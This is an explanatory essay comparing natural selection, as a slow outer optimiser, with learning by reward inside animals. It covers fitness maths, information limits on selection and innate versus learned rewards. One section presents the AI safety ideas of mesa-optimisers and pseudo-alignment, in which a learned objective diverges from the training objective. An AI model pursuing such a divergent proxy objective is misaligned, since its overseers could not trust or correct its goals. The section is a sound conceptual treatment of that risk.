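# Evolution as a slow outer optimiser, and why fast learners can drift from its objective

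## What does it mean to call evolution an optimiser with a faster learner inside it?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Learning also changes how animals behave, but within a single life, sometimes within seconds. In an animal with a brain, learning happens inside the slower process of selection, because selection shapes the brain that the animal starts life with, including what feels good and what hurts. The brain then uses experience to determine what the animal does.

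An animal may learn to pursue something that went along with reproduction in its ancestors' world but no longer does, and selection can take a long time to respond because it acts about once a generation. AI safety researchers compare this to training AI systems, which people also shape and correct from outside, while the systems may learn and act much faster. How good the comparison is remains in dispute.

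### Selection and fitness

Darwin used wolves to explain natural selection. Some wolves have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more pups, and the pups tend to have long legs too. After enough generations, long legs are the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells the example and gives the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin drew from Darwin's argument: individuals vary, the variants differ in how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. A population can meet all these conditions and still not change, for instance when selection keeps several variants in balance.

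Fitness measures success in this process. In the simplest models, it is the average number of surviving offspring that organisms of a given type leave. The average matters because a wolf with every advantage may still die in a rockfall before it breeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, many philosophers therefore treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. Fitness also depends on the environment, so long legs may be worth little in dense forest.

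Even the average can mislead. Take one organism that leaves two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three, and suppose that parents die after breeding. Both average two. But the steady lineage quadruples every two years while the variable one triples, so after ten years there are 1,024 descendants of the first organism and 243 of the second. (The encyclopedia, which takes the example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, prints 512 for the steady lineage, one doubling short.)

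Whether a variant spreads depends on its fitness compared with that of its rivals. For organisms that reproduce without sex, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard rule:

p′ = p × w / w̄

Here p is the variant's current share of the population, p′ is its expected share in the next generation, w is its fitness and w̄ is the population's average fitness. If 1 bird in 100 carries a variant that gives it 5 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest, and we ignore the complications of sexual reproduction, then w is 1.05, the other birds' fitness is 1, and w̄ is 1.0005. After one generation the variant's share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent. It takes about 50 generations to reach 10 per cent, 95 to pass half and 189 to pass 99 per cent.

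That is the favourable case, in which the variant has already begun to spread. A new mutation starts in a single individual and is usually lost by chance. Smith and colleagues repeat the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that a new mutation with a small advantage s escapes early extinction with a probability of roughly 2s. For a 5 per cent advantage, that is about one chance in ten.

An individual's genes can reach the next generation through its relatives' offspring as well as its own, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness therefore adds an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction to its own reproductive success, weighting each effect by relatedness, r, which is one half for full siblings. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, follows from this: selection favours helping a relative when c < br, where c is the reproduction the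 helper loses and b is the reproduction the relative gains. Selection would favour a bird giving up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more, because three times one half is more than one.

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, point out that the help a bird receives from its neighbours should be counted towards the neighbours' inclusive fitness, since otherwise the same chick is counted twice. Some biologists have proposed a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the received help back in. Wild and West reply that the complaints behind the proposal rest on a misreading, and that the rival measure cannot by itself predict the direction of selection.

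### Does selection optimise?

Loosely, an optimiser is any process that keeps changing something towards a higher score. Natural selection looks like one, and some researchers treat it as literally one. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) starts from the Price equation, a general mathematical identity for evolutionary change, and derives gradient-following, the step-by-step uphill movement that also trains neural networks. The biologist Alan Grafen had already used the same equation to argue that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their fitness.

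Population geneticists are mostly sceptical of calling evolution an optimiser, and Birch (2015) explains why in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection does not have to raise average fitness, and a population does not have to settle where average fitness is highest. In 1964 the geneticist P. A. P. Moran built a model with two interacting genes in which average fitness falls. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm offspring that carry it alongside different genes. The problem is worse when the value of a trait depends on how many others have it. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours takes their light, and its genes spread. Once every tree is tall, they all put energy into extra trunk and none gets more light than before.

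Birch is also unpersuaded by the formal results. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", which *Direct From Darwin* describes as an ascent theorem, holds exactly for only one component of the change in average fitness, so average fitness can still fall. Birch thinks Grafen's results do not establish a general maximisation principle either. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, reach a similar conclusion from ecology, that treating evolution as pure optimisation works only when the feedback between organisms and their environment takes a particularly simple form. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, add that organisms "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for doing well enough, and that some evolutionary change is due to chance.

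Evolution does not reliably produce the fittest possible organism. Birch suggests looking for maximisation in particular traits under particular conditions, but for most purposes we need only the even weaker claim that variants whose bearers out-reproduce their rivals tend to become more common. This sorting has no goal or foresight, so a variant that would save the lineage in a drought a century from now gains no advantage from that today. Which variants are favoured also changes whenever climate, predators or competitors change. "Evolution's objective" is shorthand for whatever the sorting tends to increase at the time.

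### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The number can also be a penalty, and it doesn't specify the right action. *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes this point in its coverage of Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for their work on the method.

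Rewards often come late, so the learner also builds up values, which are predictions of the reward to come. In the simplest version it corrects each prediction by a fraction of its error:

new V = V + α × (r − V)

V is the current prediction, r is the reward received (in Hamilton's rule, r stood for relatedness) and α is the learning rate. Suppose a young bird has no expectation about red berries, so V starts at 0. Every berry it eats is sweet, with a reward of 1, and α is 0.2. V rises to 0.2 after one berry, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. The bird has gone from indifference to a strong preference in one morning's feeding, while the gene in the earlier example needed 95 generations to reach half the population.

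Brains appear to do something similar. The US National Science Foundation traces the evidence to a 1995 study that linked the behaviour of dopamine-releasing neurons to temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from successive changes in its own predictions.

### The two loops

Evolution and learning are connected through the reward, which an animal gets from its genome, whereas in engineering a programmer usually writes it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) calls learning the inner loop and evolution the outer loop. A genome g specifies a starting brain and an innate reward, R_g. Over the animal's lifetime, learning changes the brain in ways that tend to increase R_g. The frequency of g then rises or falls depending on how many descendants the animal leaves.

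Written as a two-level optimisation, in a form adapted from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, it looks like this:

Inner loop: starting from θ₀(g), change θ to increase E[ R_g(x₁) + R_g(x₂) + … + R_g(x_T) ]

Outer loop: change g to increase F(g) = E[ f(h) ]

- g is the genome, and θ is the state of the brain, which one can think of as the strengths of its connections. θ₀(g) is the brain that g builds before any learning.
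- x₁ to x_T are the animal's situations, including the state of its own body, from the first moment of life to the last, T. R_g(x) is the innate reward that g attaches to situation x.
- h is the whole life history that results when this learner meets its environment, and f(h) is the reproductive success of that life.
- E[ ] means the average over chance. In the inner loop the animal is in one particular environment; in the outer loop the average also runs over all the environments that carriers of g are likely to meet.
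- F(g) is therefore the fitness of the genome, and selection acts on it by the rule given earlier: p′(g) = p(g) × F(g) / F̄, where p(g) is the genome's share of the population and F̄ is the population's average fitness.

The reproductive score f appears only in the outer line. Learning responds to R_g and has no access to f, and what an animal learns does not rewrite its genome. The word is "increase" rather than "maximise" because the argument made by Singh and colleagues does not require either search to find the true optimum, although they define an ideal reward function as the one that maximises average fitness.

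A small simulation shows what each loop contributes. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a learning agent on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each time step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added none, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn under each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared the resulting fitness. The best reward function made thirst slightly unpleasant, although fitness did not depend on it directly. Thirst prevented eating in every environment, so the reward function could include a penalty for it, but the location of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it.

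In that study, an exhaustive computer search took the place of evolution. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, modelled natural evolution more closely. Their simulated agents inherit a parent's reward function with mutations, learn from it throughout life, and have more offspring if they keep up their energy. Abrantes and colleagues describe another complication, which arises when many learners share a world. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so the reward function that would best serve fitness keeps changing as they all learn.

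### Fitness, innate reward and learned values

The formula separates three things that people treat as one in everyday talk about what an animal "wants". A bird might hatch liking sweetness and disliking bitterness. If the sweet berries in its home valley are red and grow on one kind of shrub, within a few weeks the bird will fly to red shrubs on sight.

The bird's fitness depends on how many of its own chicks survive and how many of its relatives' chicks do, with the latter discounted for relatedness. The bird doesn't need to know this. Its innate reward is sweetness, and its learned value is its attraction to the red shrub, which a bird of the same species raised in a valley with blue berries would not have. Singh and colleagues use older terms from psychology, calling innate rewards primary rewards and treating learned values as the basis of secondary rewards.

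A bird's learned values can stop matching its tastes, and its tastes can stop matching what helps it reproduce, but the first mismatch is corrected much faster. If the red berries turn bitter one autumn, the bird's learned value for them is wrong, but it corrects the mistake within a few meals by tasting them. If a new shrub arrives whose berries are sweet but slowly make the birds infertile, nothing in the bird's experience signals an error. The more efficiently it learns, the more of the harmful berries it eats, and the error is corrected only as birds with different tastes out-reproduce the rest.

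Innate rewards go well beyond food and pain. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Two observations count against the explanation psychologists once hoped for, that animals learn to value exploring because it leads to food or safety. A learned reward fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the appeal of exploring does not fade in that way. Children also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. Innate and learned rewards can still be hard to tell apart in a real animal, and much of what people care about probably mixes the two.

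### The vocabulary from AI research

Much of AI safety's language for this structure comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which examines what happens if training, itself an optimisation process, produces a neural network that also optimises. The training process is the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. A trained network that runs its own optimisation is a mesa-optimiser, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and was chosen to contrast with "meta". Earlier writers had used the phrase "optimization daemons", which came out of discussions about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace it, partly because it made such an optimiser sound like a person.

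Inner alignment, in their terms, is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers intended. Only the inner problem has a counterpart in biology, since nobody intended anything by natural selection. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its training record. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two objectives would lead it to different places. An agent that heads for the red objects is "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its objective agreed with the base objective on past data but does not agree in general.

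Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain these ideas. Evolution is the base optimiser, inclusive fitness is the base objective and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser. A decision not to have children may be a case where the brain's objective diverges from inclusive fitness. Their definition of an optimiser requires a system that searches through options and contains an explicit representation of its objective. Natural selection does not strictly meet this definition, because a population of wolves contains no representation of fitness. A bird that picks berries out of habit may not meet it either, although it is certainly a learner. They also describe a single objective function stored in the human brain, whereas the berry example needs both an innate reward and a learned value. For these reasons the broader terms "outer optimiser" and "inner learner" suit the biology better. Whether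 the training of AI systems has this two-loop structure is a separate question, and the paper's argument does not depend on the comparison with evolution. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it will probably not survive intense scrutiny.

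## Why would slow selection build a fast learner at all?

Birds that eat sweet but slowly sterilising berries will lose their taste for them only as fast as selection can change an inherited trait. Animal and plant breeders estimate that speed with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average trait value, weighted by each parent's number of offspring, and the population's average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on. R, the response, is how far the population's average moves in one generation.

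Suppose sweet berries make up 60 per cent of the average bird's diet, but only 55 per cent of the average parent's. S is then −5 percentage points. If h² is 0.3, most of that difference came from upbringing and luck, and the next generation's average falls by only 1.5 points. At that pace the birds need 20 generations to get down to 30 per cent. That is 40 years if a generation lasts two years, whereas a young bird can learn a new preference in a morning. Real populations seldom keep up a steady pace, because selection weakens as the birds eat fewer of the berries.

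### How much can selection add in a generation?

The breeder's equation describes one trait at a time. Some geneticists have tried to work out how much information selection can add to a whole genome, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities.

The easiest way to estimate how much information selection can add per generation is to count deaths. If two parents have 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the 16 survive to breed. Selection has picked one in eight, which gives at most three bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and gets a limit of about one bit per generation for mammals, though he later added a note that simulations did not match the result. According to a summary of the debate on the discussion site LessWrong, the argument goes back to R. P. Worden's *A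 Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), and the three bits are for the whole species, not for each couple. Worden's estimate was lower, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of the organism.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had made a similar calculation decades earlier. He built on Haldane's finding that the number of deaths needed for one gene variant to replace another does not depend on how strong selection is. Weak selection spreads the same deaths over more generations. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts how Kimura noticed that this number of deaths corresponds to the information gained. In the simplest case, if one individual in 1,024 carries a variant and selection spreads it to everyone, the population gains ten bits.

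Turning this into a rate requires knowing how much reproduction a population loses to this kind of selection. Kimura's *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960) puts the loss at 0.199 on a logarithmic scale, or about 18 per cent of the population's reproductive capacity each generation. Dividing 0.199 by the natural logarithm of 2 gives 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura derived the 0.199 from Haldane's estimate of one gene replacement every 300 generations and his own hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to keep the total reproduction lost to selection low. His *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) gives the same estimate, about 100 million bits (12 megabytes), for the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

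The physicist David MacKay argued that sex greatly raises the limit. In his model, every individual leaves two offspring and the fitter half of them survive, so counting deaths would allow one bit per generation. A population without sex gains roughly that much, but MacKay found that one with sex gains on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. For example, suppose there are 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version that are equally common, and sex shuffles them at random. The average individual has 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the top half breed, the parents average about 5,040, and so do their offspring, because heritability in this model is 1. Sex then shuffles the genes again and restores most of the variation, while an asexual population has to wait for new mutations.

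MacKay's result depends on each good gene helping by the same amount whatever the other genes are. Real genes interact, and shuffling can break up combinations that work well.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size and C measures how much individuals differ in relative fitness. The factor k is 1 for asexual populations and 2 where selection acts on both parents. This bound is higher than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor of about N. Hledík and colleagues explain that the earlier limits came from models without chance and hold only when selection is very strong. If only individuals with a new variant could breed, the variant would take over in one generation, but this would require the most variation in fitness per bit. Weak selection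 on many genes at once requires far less, because more of its effect goes into whether a variant takes over and less into how quickly it spreads.

With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and a modest C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could determine a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains.

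Measuring the information that genomes already contain is no easier. A common method counts the DNA sites where a mutation would do harm and assigns each two bits. For humans this gives at least 49 megabytes, enough for about 80 books. But Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show that this method can fail badly. In their model genome of 5 million sites, every gene interacts with every other, and evolution gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, when any single change would be harmful. The method then counts 10 million bits, although selection has never altered most of the sequence.

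The estimates range from a fraction of a bit to several hundred bits per generation, and the high figures depend on favourable assumptions. Even 600 bits is little for a brain. In laboratory tasks, people act on roughly 10 bits of information a second, or 600 a minute, though they don't retain most of it.

### A genome too small for the brain

The genome has a limited capacity, however long selection has acted on it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and at two bits each it can hold at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared this with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or some 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full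 list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it encoded nothing else.

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, a mammal's genes can only supply rules for growing the brain's wiring. The bottleneck doesn't affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million. Its genes can therefore specify each connection, and the wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

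Short rules can produce large and useful structures, so Zador argues that the rest of the wiring need not come from learning. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hunt without practice, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own species.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a small "genome" can pass on to a much larger neural network. They trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable connections to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98 per cent accuracy. They then trained a second network, the genome, to generate those connections from labels attached to each pair of neurons. The genome had only about 2,000 parameters, a 322-fold compression. A large network built from it scored 94 per cent before any training, while a randomly connected one would score 10 per cent. With more than 1,000-fold compression,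 the score was still 79 per cent.

The researchers then gave the large network pictures of clothing instead of digits. With its inherited wiring, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connections. In experiments with harder tasks than digit recognition, the compressed wiring did help the network learn new tasks. A small genome can therefore supply a lot of competence, but how useful that competence is in a new situation depends on what the rules have captured.

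### Acting in advance

Richard Dawkins, in chapter 4 of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), gives a different reason for brains: genes are too slow to control behaviour directly. Genes work by controlling which proteins cells make. Building an embryo that way takes months, but a mouse has only a fraction of a second to react when an owl swoops. The blogger swap reproduces the passage at length in *Book Notes* (2021).

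Dawkins explains the problem with a science fiction story, *A for Andromeda*, by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. A civilisation 200 light years away broadcasts instructions for building a computer, and people on Earth build it. The computer, which comes close to taking over the world, cannot ask its designers what to do, since a question would take 200 years to reach them and the answer another 200 to come back. Everything it needs has to be in the original program, which the designers wrote without knowing what sort of planet would receive it.

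Genes could not have encoded the right action for every situation either. Dawkins compares the problem to writing a chess program. There are too many possible positions for the programmer to store a good move for each one, so the programmer supplies the rules and some general advice, then takes no part in the game. Similarly, Dawkins says, genes build a brain in advance and leave the decisions to it. He knows this is a metaphor. The gene variants that became common were those that helped build brains that coped well with emergencies such as owl attacks.

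The time lag is a good argument for a nervous system, but it doesn't fully explain learning, because reflexes are fast too. Zador mentions that mice have an innate defensive response to a looming shape overhead. Learning becomes useful when an animal meets situations for which no inherited response is right, so the explanation also needs Dawkins's point about the chess program.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich separates these cases in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). Under short-leash control, in his terms, genes build in a particular response to a particular trigger. Under long-leash control, they build in general goals, and the individual works out how to achieve them. Engineers face a similar choice with a Mars rover, which radio signals take minutes to reach. They can program it to stop whenever a wheel slips, or give it a destination and let it find a route. Only the second program is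 likely to cope with an unexpected crater.

Humans have both kinds of control. Blinking at an approaching insect is short-leash control, and planning a career is long-leash control. Long-leash control lets people pursue their goals in ways that do nothing for their genes, which is the main subject of Stanovich's book. A creature with only fixed responses can also harm its reproduction if its surroundings change, but it will not invent new ways of doing so.

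### When learning pays

Learning has disadvantages. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive that month. The slower starter needs some compensating advantage, such as being able to find food in places that its genes could not have specified. For example, an animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees and learn where the fruit trees are.

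David Stephens showed in *Change, regularity, and value in the evolution of animal learning* (1991) that selection favours learning when the world changes between generations but stays predictable within a lifetime. Inherited preferences are then often out of date, while experience is a good guide to what comes next. The common view that learning is an adaptation to a changing world is therefore only partly right, because it leaves out when the change happens.

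A simplified version compares two probabilities. Let p be the chance that the choice that was best for an animal's ancestors is still the best one, and q the chance that the animal's early experience points to the right choice. An animal with a fixed preference is right with probability p, and one that follows its experience is right with probability q. If learning has a cost c, measured on the same scale, it pays when

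q − c > p

Let p be the chance that a fixed preference picks the best option, q the chance that a learned one does, and c the fitness lost to learning, here 0.05. Selection favours learning when q − c is greater than p. In a stable world, where p is 0.95 and q is 0.9, the fixed preference is better. If the best option changes at random from one generation to the next, p falls to 0.5 while q stays at 0.9, and learning is much better. If the world also changes so fast within a lifetime that early experience is worthless, q falls to 0.5 as well. The fixed preference is then better again, even though this world changes the most, because learning lowers fitness without improving choices.

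This comparison of averages can understate the advantage of learning. When an inherited preference is wrong, every bird that carries it is wrong in the same year, and uneven reproduction hurts the lineage just as it hurt the organism that alternated between one offspring and three. If learners make their mistakes independently, their lineage's reproduction varies less from year to year.

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002), Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki put fruit flies in conditions that ought to favour learning. The flies could lay their eggs on two fruit-flavoured media, orange and pineapple. For a few hours, one medium contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The researchers then offered both flavours without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour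 between generations, so an inherited liking for orange or pineapple did not help for long, and a fly had to remember which flavour had been bitter.

The researchers continued the selection for 51 generations. From about generation 15, flies from the selected populations clearly avoided the flavour that had been bitter several hours earlier. They also did better with flavours their ancestors had never met, so they had not merely inherited a response to orange and pineapple. In further tests, they learned faster and remembered for longer. In a later study, the same researchers found that larvae from the better-learning populations competed less well when food was scarce.

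That experiment shows that selection can improve learning within a few dozen generations, but it does not vary the two kinds of change that Stephens distinguished. Aimee Dunlap and Stephens did so in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). They again used flies, flavours and quinine, and kept replicate populations for 30 generations. They varied whether the better flavour for laying eggs stayed the same and how reliably the quinine indicated it. Learning improved where the quinine was reliable and the better flavour was unpredictable. Selection acted against learning where the quinine was unreliable and the better flavour stayed the same, as the model predicts.

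These are unusually direct tests, although the researchers decided which eggs would survive and the flies had only two options. The tests also relied on the flies' innate dislike of quinine. The flies learned which flavour had been bitter, not which would lead to more offspring, and the researchers had arranged for bitterness to indicate the worse choice. If they had bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had been bitter, the best learners would have left the fewest descendants.

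### The firm whose only signal is bankruptcy

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes the relation between the slow process and the fast one using the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years, the owner makes millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, which shop to rent and what to advertise, and at the end receives one bit of information about all of them. If the firm fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was a bad accountant, too little research or a war on another continent.

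If many firms try different things, good decisions will on average be more common among those that survive. This is an extremely wasteful way to make progress, but nobody needs to understand why a decision was good. Natural selection works like this, with death and reproduction in place of bankruptcy and profit.

A learner can do better by working out which decisions led to which results, which researchers call credit assignment. Gwern illustrates this with a tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a program learns the video game Pong. It plays 100 games of about 200 moves each and wins 12. It then raises the probability of all 2,400 moves from the games it won and lowers the probability of all 17,600 from the games it lost, including the good ones. Over thousands of games, the errors tend to cancel out. In a comparison Gwern cites, even this crude method needs only a third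 to a tenth as much experience as an evolutionary one. Programs that build a model of their surroundings can learn faster still. One learned to balance a pole in about 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to learn the same task in 10,000.

Learning this quickly usually depends on a more frequent signal than survival. The managers of a real firm look at sales or the number of daily users instead of waiting for bankruptcy, so they can change course within a week. But a manager who gets very good at attracting daily users may still ruin the company, because more users don't always mean more profit. Gwern therefore describes two levels, a slow outer signal that measures the real outcome and a fast inner signal that may be systematically wrong. The outer signal constrains the inner one by eliminating the firms or animals whose inner signals lead them too far from that outcome. Gwern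 applies the same scheme to AI, multicellular bodies and pain.

A team at DeepMind built a system of this kind in 2018 for a capture-the-flag video game. Each of 30 agents learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. After sets of matches, a program replaced the agents that had performed badly with altered copies of better ones, and the alterations included the internal rewards. Winning was the outer signal, so the program would eventually replace an agent that collected many points but lost its matches.

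Gwern calls the outer signal unbiased, meaning right on average, but it is also very noisy, since well-run firms go bankrupt and healthy birds die in storms. It constrains the inner process only if success leads to copying. Gwern points out that firms hardly evolve, because a successful company cannot reproduce itself the way a bacterium can, and its offshoots may have none of the qualities that made it succeed. Organisms copy their genes far more accurately, so selection shapes them more effectively. In both cases, correction can come late. The American retailer Sears took decades to fail, and a company with enough cash can pursue the wrong target for years before it goes bankrupt.

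## Why does the learner pursue proxies instead of fitness?

Misleading inner signals would be much less of a problem for animals if their innate reward were fitness itself. A bird would be rewarded whenever one of its chicks survived to breed, and it would eat, keep warm and mate only as means to that end. Singh and colleagues call this a fitness-based reward.

In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people don't simply want offspring and work out the rest. "Utility" is the economists' word for whatever a chooser tries to increase, so an inherited utility in their model does the job of an innate reward. They distinguish facts that stay the same for thousands of generations, such as that fatty food supplies energy and sunlight helps the body make vitamin D, from local and brief ones, such as where the prey is this morning. A person who knew both kinds could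 pursue offspring directly, but nobody is born knowing about vitamin D. Selection can't supply that knowledge, but it can spread a liking for whatever the stable facts make useful, which each individual then combines with what it sees around it.

### Offspring are too few and too late

The young bird in the earlier example learned to like red berries from ten of them in one morning. If it learned from broods instead, at one a year, ten lessons would take ten years, and it would probably die first. Even a full nest wouldn't fully measure its fitness, because the chicks would still have to breed. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes the general point that fitness is determined over a longer time than the decision-maker's life, so organisms rely on internal systems that give feedback soon enough to learn from.

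An animal also has too few offspring to learn much from their number. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses the odds. A learner tries each option once, keeps the one that yielded more, and tosses a coin if they tie. A does better four times in nine, B does better once in nine, and they tie the other four times, so the learner settles on the worse option one time in three. Twelve trials of each option would bring the error below 5 per cent, but by then the animal would have about 36 offspring, whereas a couple in a stable population averages two that survive.

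Animals that inherit a liking for A need no trials and average 5/3 offspring, while learners average 14/9 once they have settled on an option. If the two types start out equally common, the animals that inherit the liking outnumber the learners by about two to one after ten generations.

This works only if A was also the better option for the animal's ancestors. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers new options. An individual chooses repeatedly between two of them, such as two unfamiliar patches of forest, without knowing how much food each tends to yield. Each amount of food goes with a certain rate of producing offspring. Although the patches are new, this relation between food and offspring is old, so selection can build it into the individual as a utility function that scores each meal by its usual effect on reproduction. Robson shows that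 this function, together with a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the choices that are best for fitness when there are many visits. He also shows that any rule that succeeds whatever the options are like must behave as if it contained this same function.

Getting more food on average doesn't always mean having more offspring. Suppose a bird's offspring rate is the square root of the day's food. One patch yields 4 units every day, and another yields 0 or 9 with equal probability. The second patch has more food on average, 4.5 units against 4, but its average offspring rate is 1.5, compared with 2 for the steady patch. A bird that preferred more food on average would choose the second patch and have fewer offspring.

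Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes an experiment in which great tits chose between two options without knowing how likely each was to pay out. The birds gave up some immediate gains to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest payoff that theory allows. Robson also compares utility to the scores in a chess program such as Deep Blue, which looks a few moves ahead and then adds up points for the pieces and the position. Those points could come from statistics on thousands of finished games. A queen scores highly because players who keep their queen tend to win, although the rules award nothing for having one.

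Scores also take up less room in the genome than instructions. With 100 kinds of food, specifying which to choose from every possible pair would take 4,950 rules, while scoring each food would take 100 scores and a way to compare them.

Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Robson's models do start from very simplified problems, and they show what selection would favour there, which may not be what evolved. The argument from small numbers is stronger. Birds and mammals have too few young to learn from, and most fish have thousands but never see what becomes of them.

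### When the animal misjudges its situation

A clever enough animal might not need to learn from how many offspring it has. It could reason that food keeps it alive and that staying alive lets it breed, and so eat even if it didn't enjoy eating. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) work out when such reasoning would be good enough.

Their animal makes a single choice. It can accept an option, such as a meal that is risky to get, or reject it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Three quantities matter:

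- p is the real chance of success if the animal accepts, and q is the real chance if it rejects.
- δ is the animal's own estimate of p − q, which it forms from imperfect signals.
- y is the utility of eating as such, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0.

The animal accepts when y + δ is greater than zero. Selection adjusts y, and the best value satisfies

E[ p − q | δ = −y ] = 0

The animal should therefore be undecided exactly when the two options are equally good on average. If it reads its signals correctly, y = 0 achieves this, and eating need not be pleasurable in itself. If it misreads them in close decisions, a like or dislike of eating itself can correct the mistake.

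In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. Fasting always gives a one-in-three chance of success, but the animal's estimate of that chance is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average it overestimates it. Without any taste for food, the animal succeeds 50 per cent of the time, no better than if it accepted every meal. The best y is 1/3, and an animal that enjoys eating that much succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. With perfect information, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the pleasure of eating recovers a little under half of what the animal loses through ignorance.

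The strength of pleasure that selection favours for an act depends on the error in the animal's estimates, so it is a poor guide to how much the act matters for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that someone who likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, needs no separate taste for courtship. Errors matter only in close decisions, because a small pleasure can't change other decisions. In another example, selection favours a distaste for one of two options even though the animal's estimates are right on average for both.

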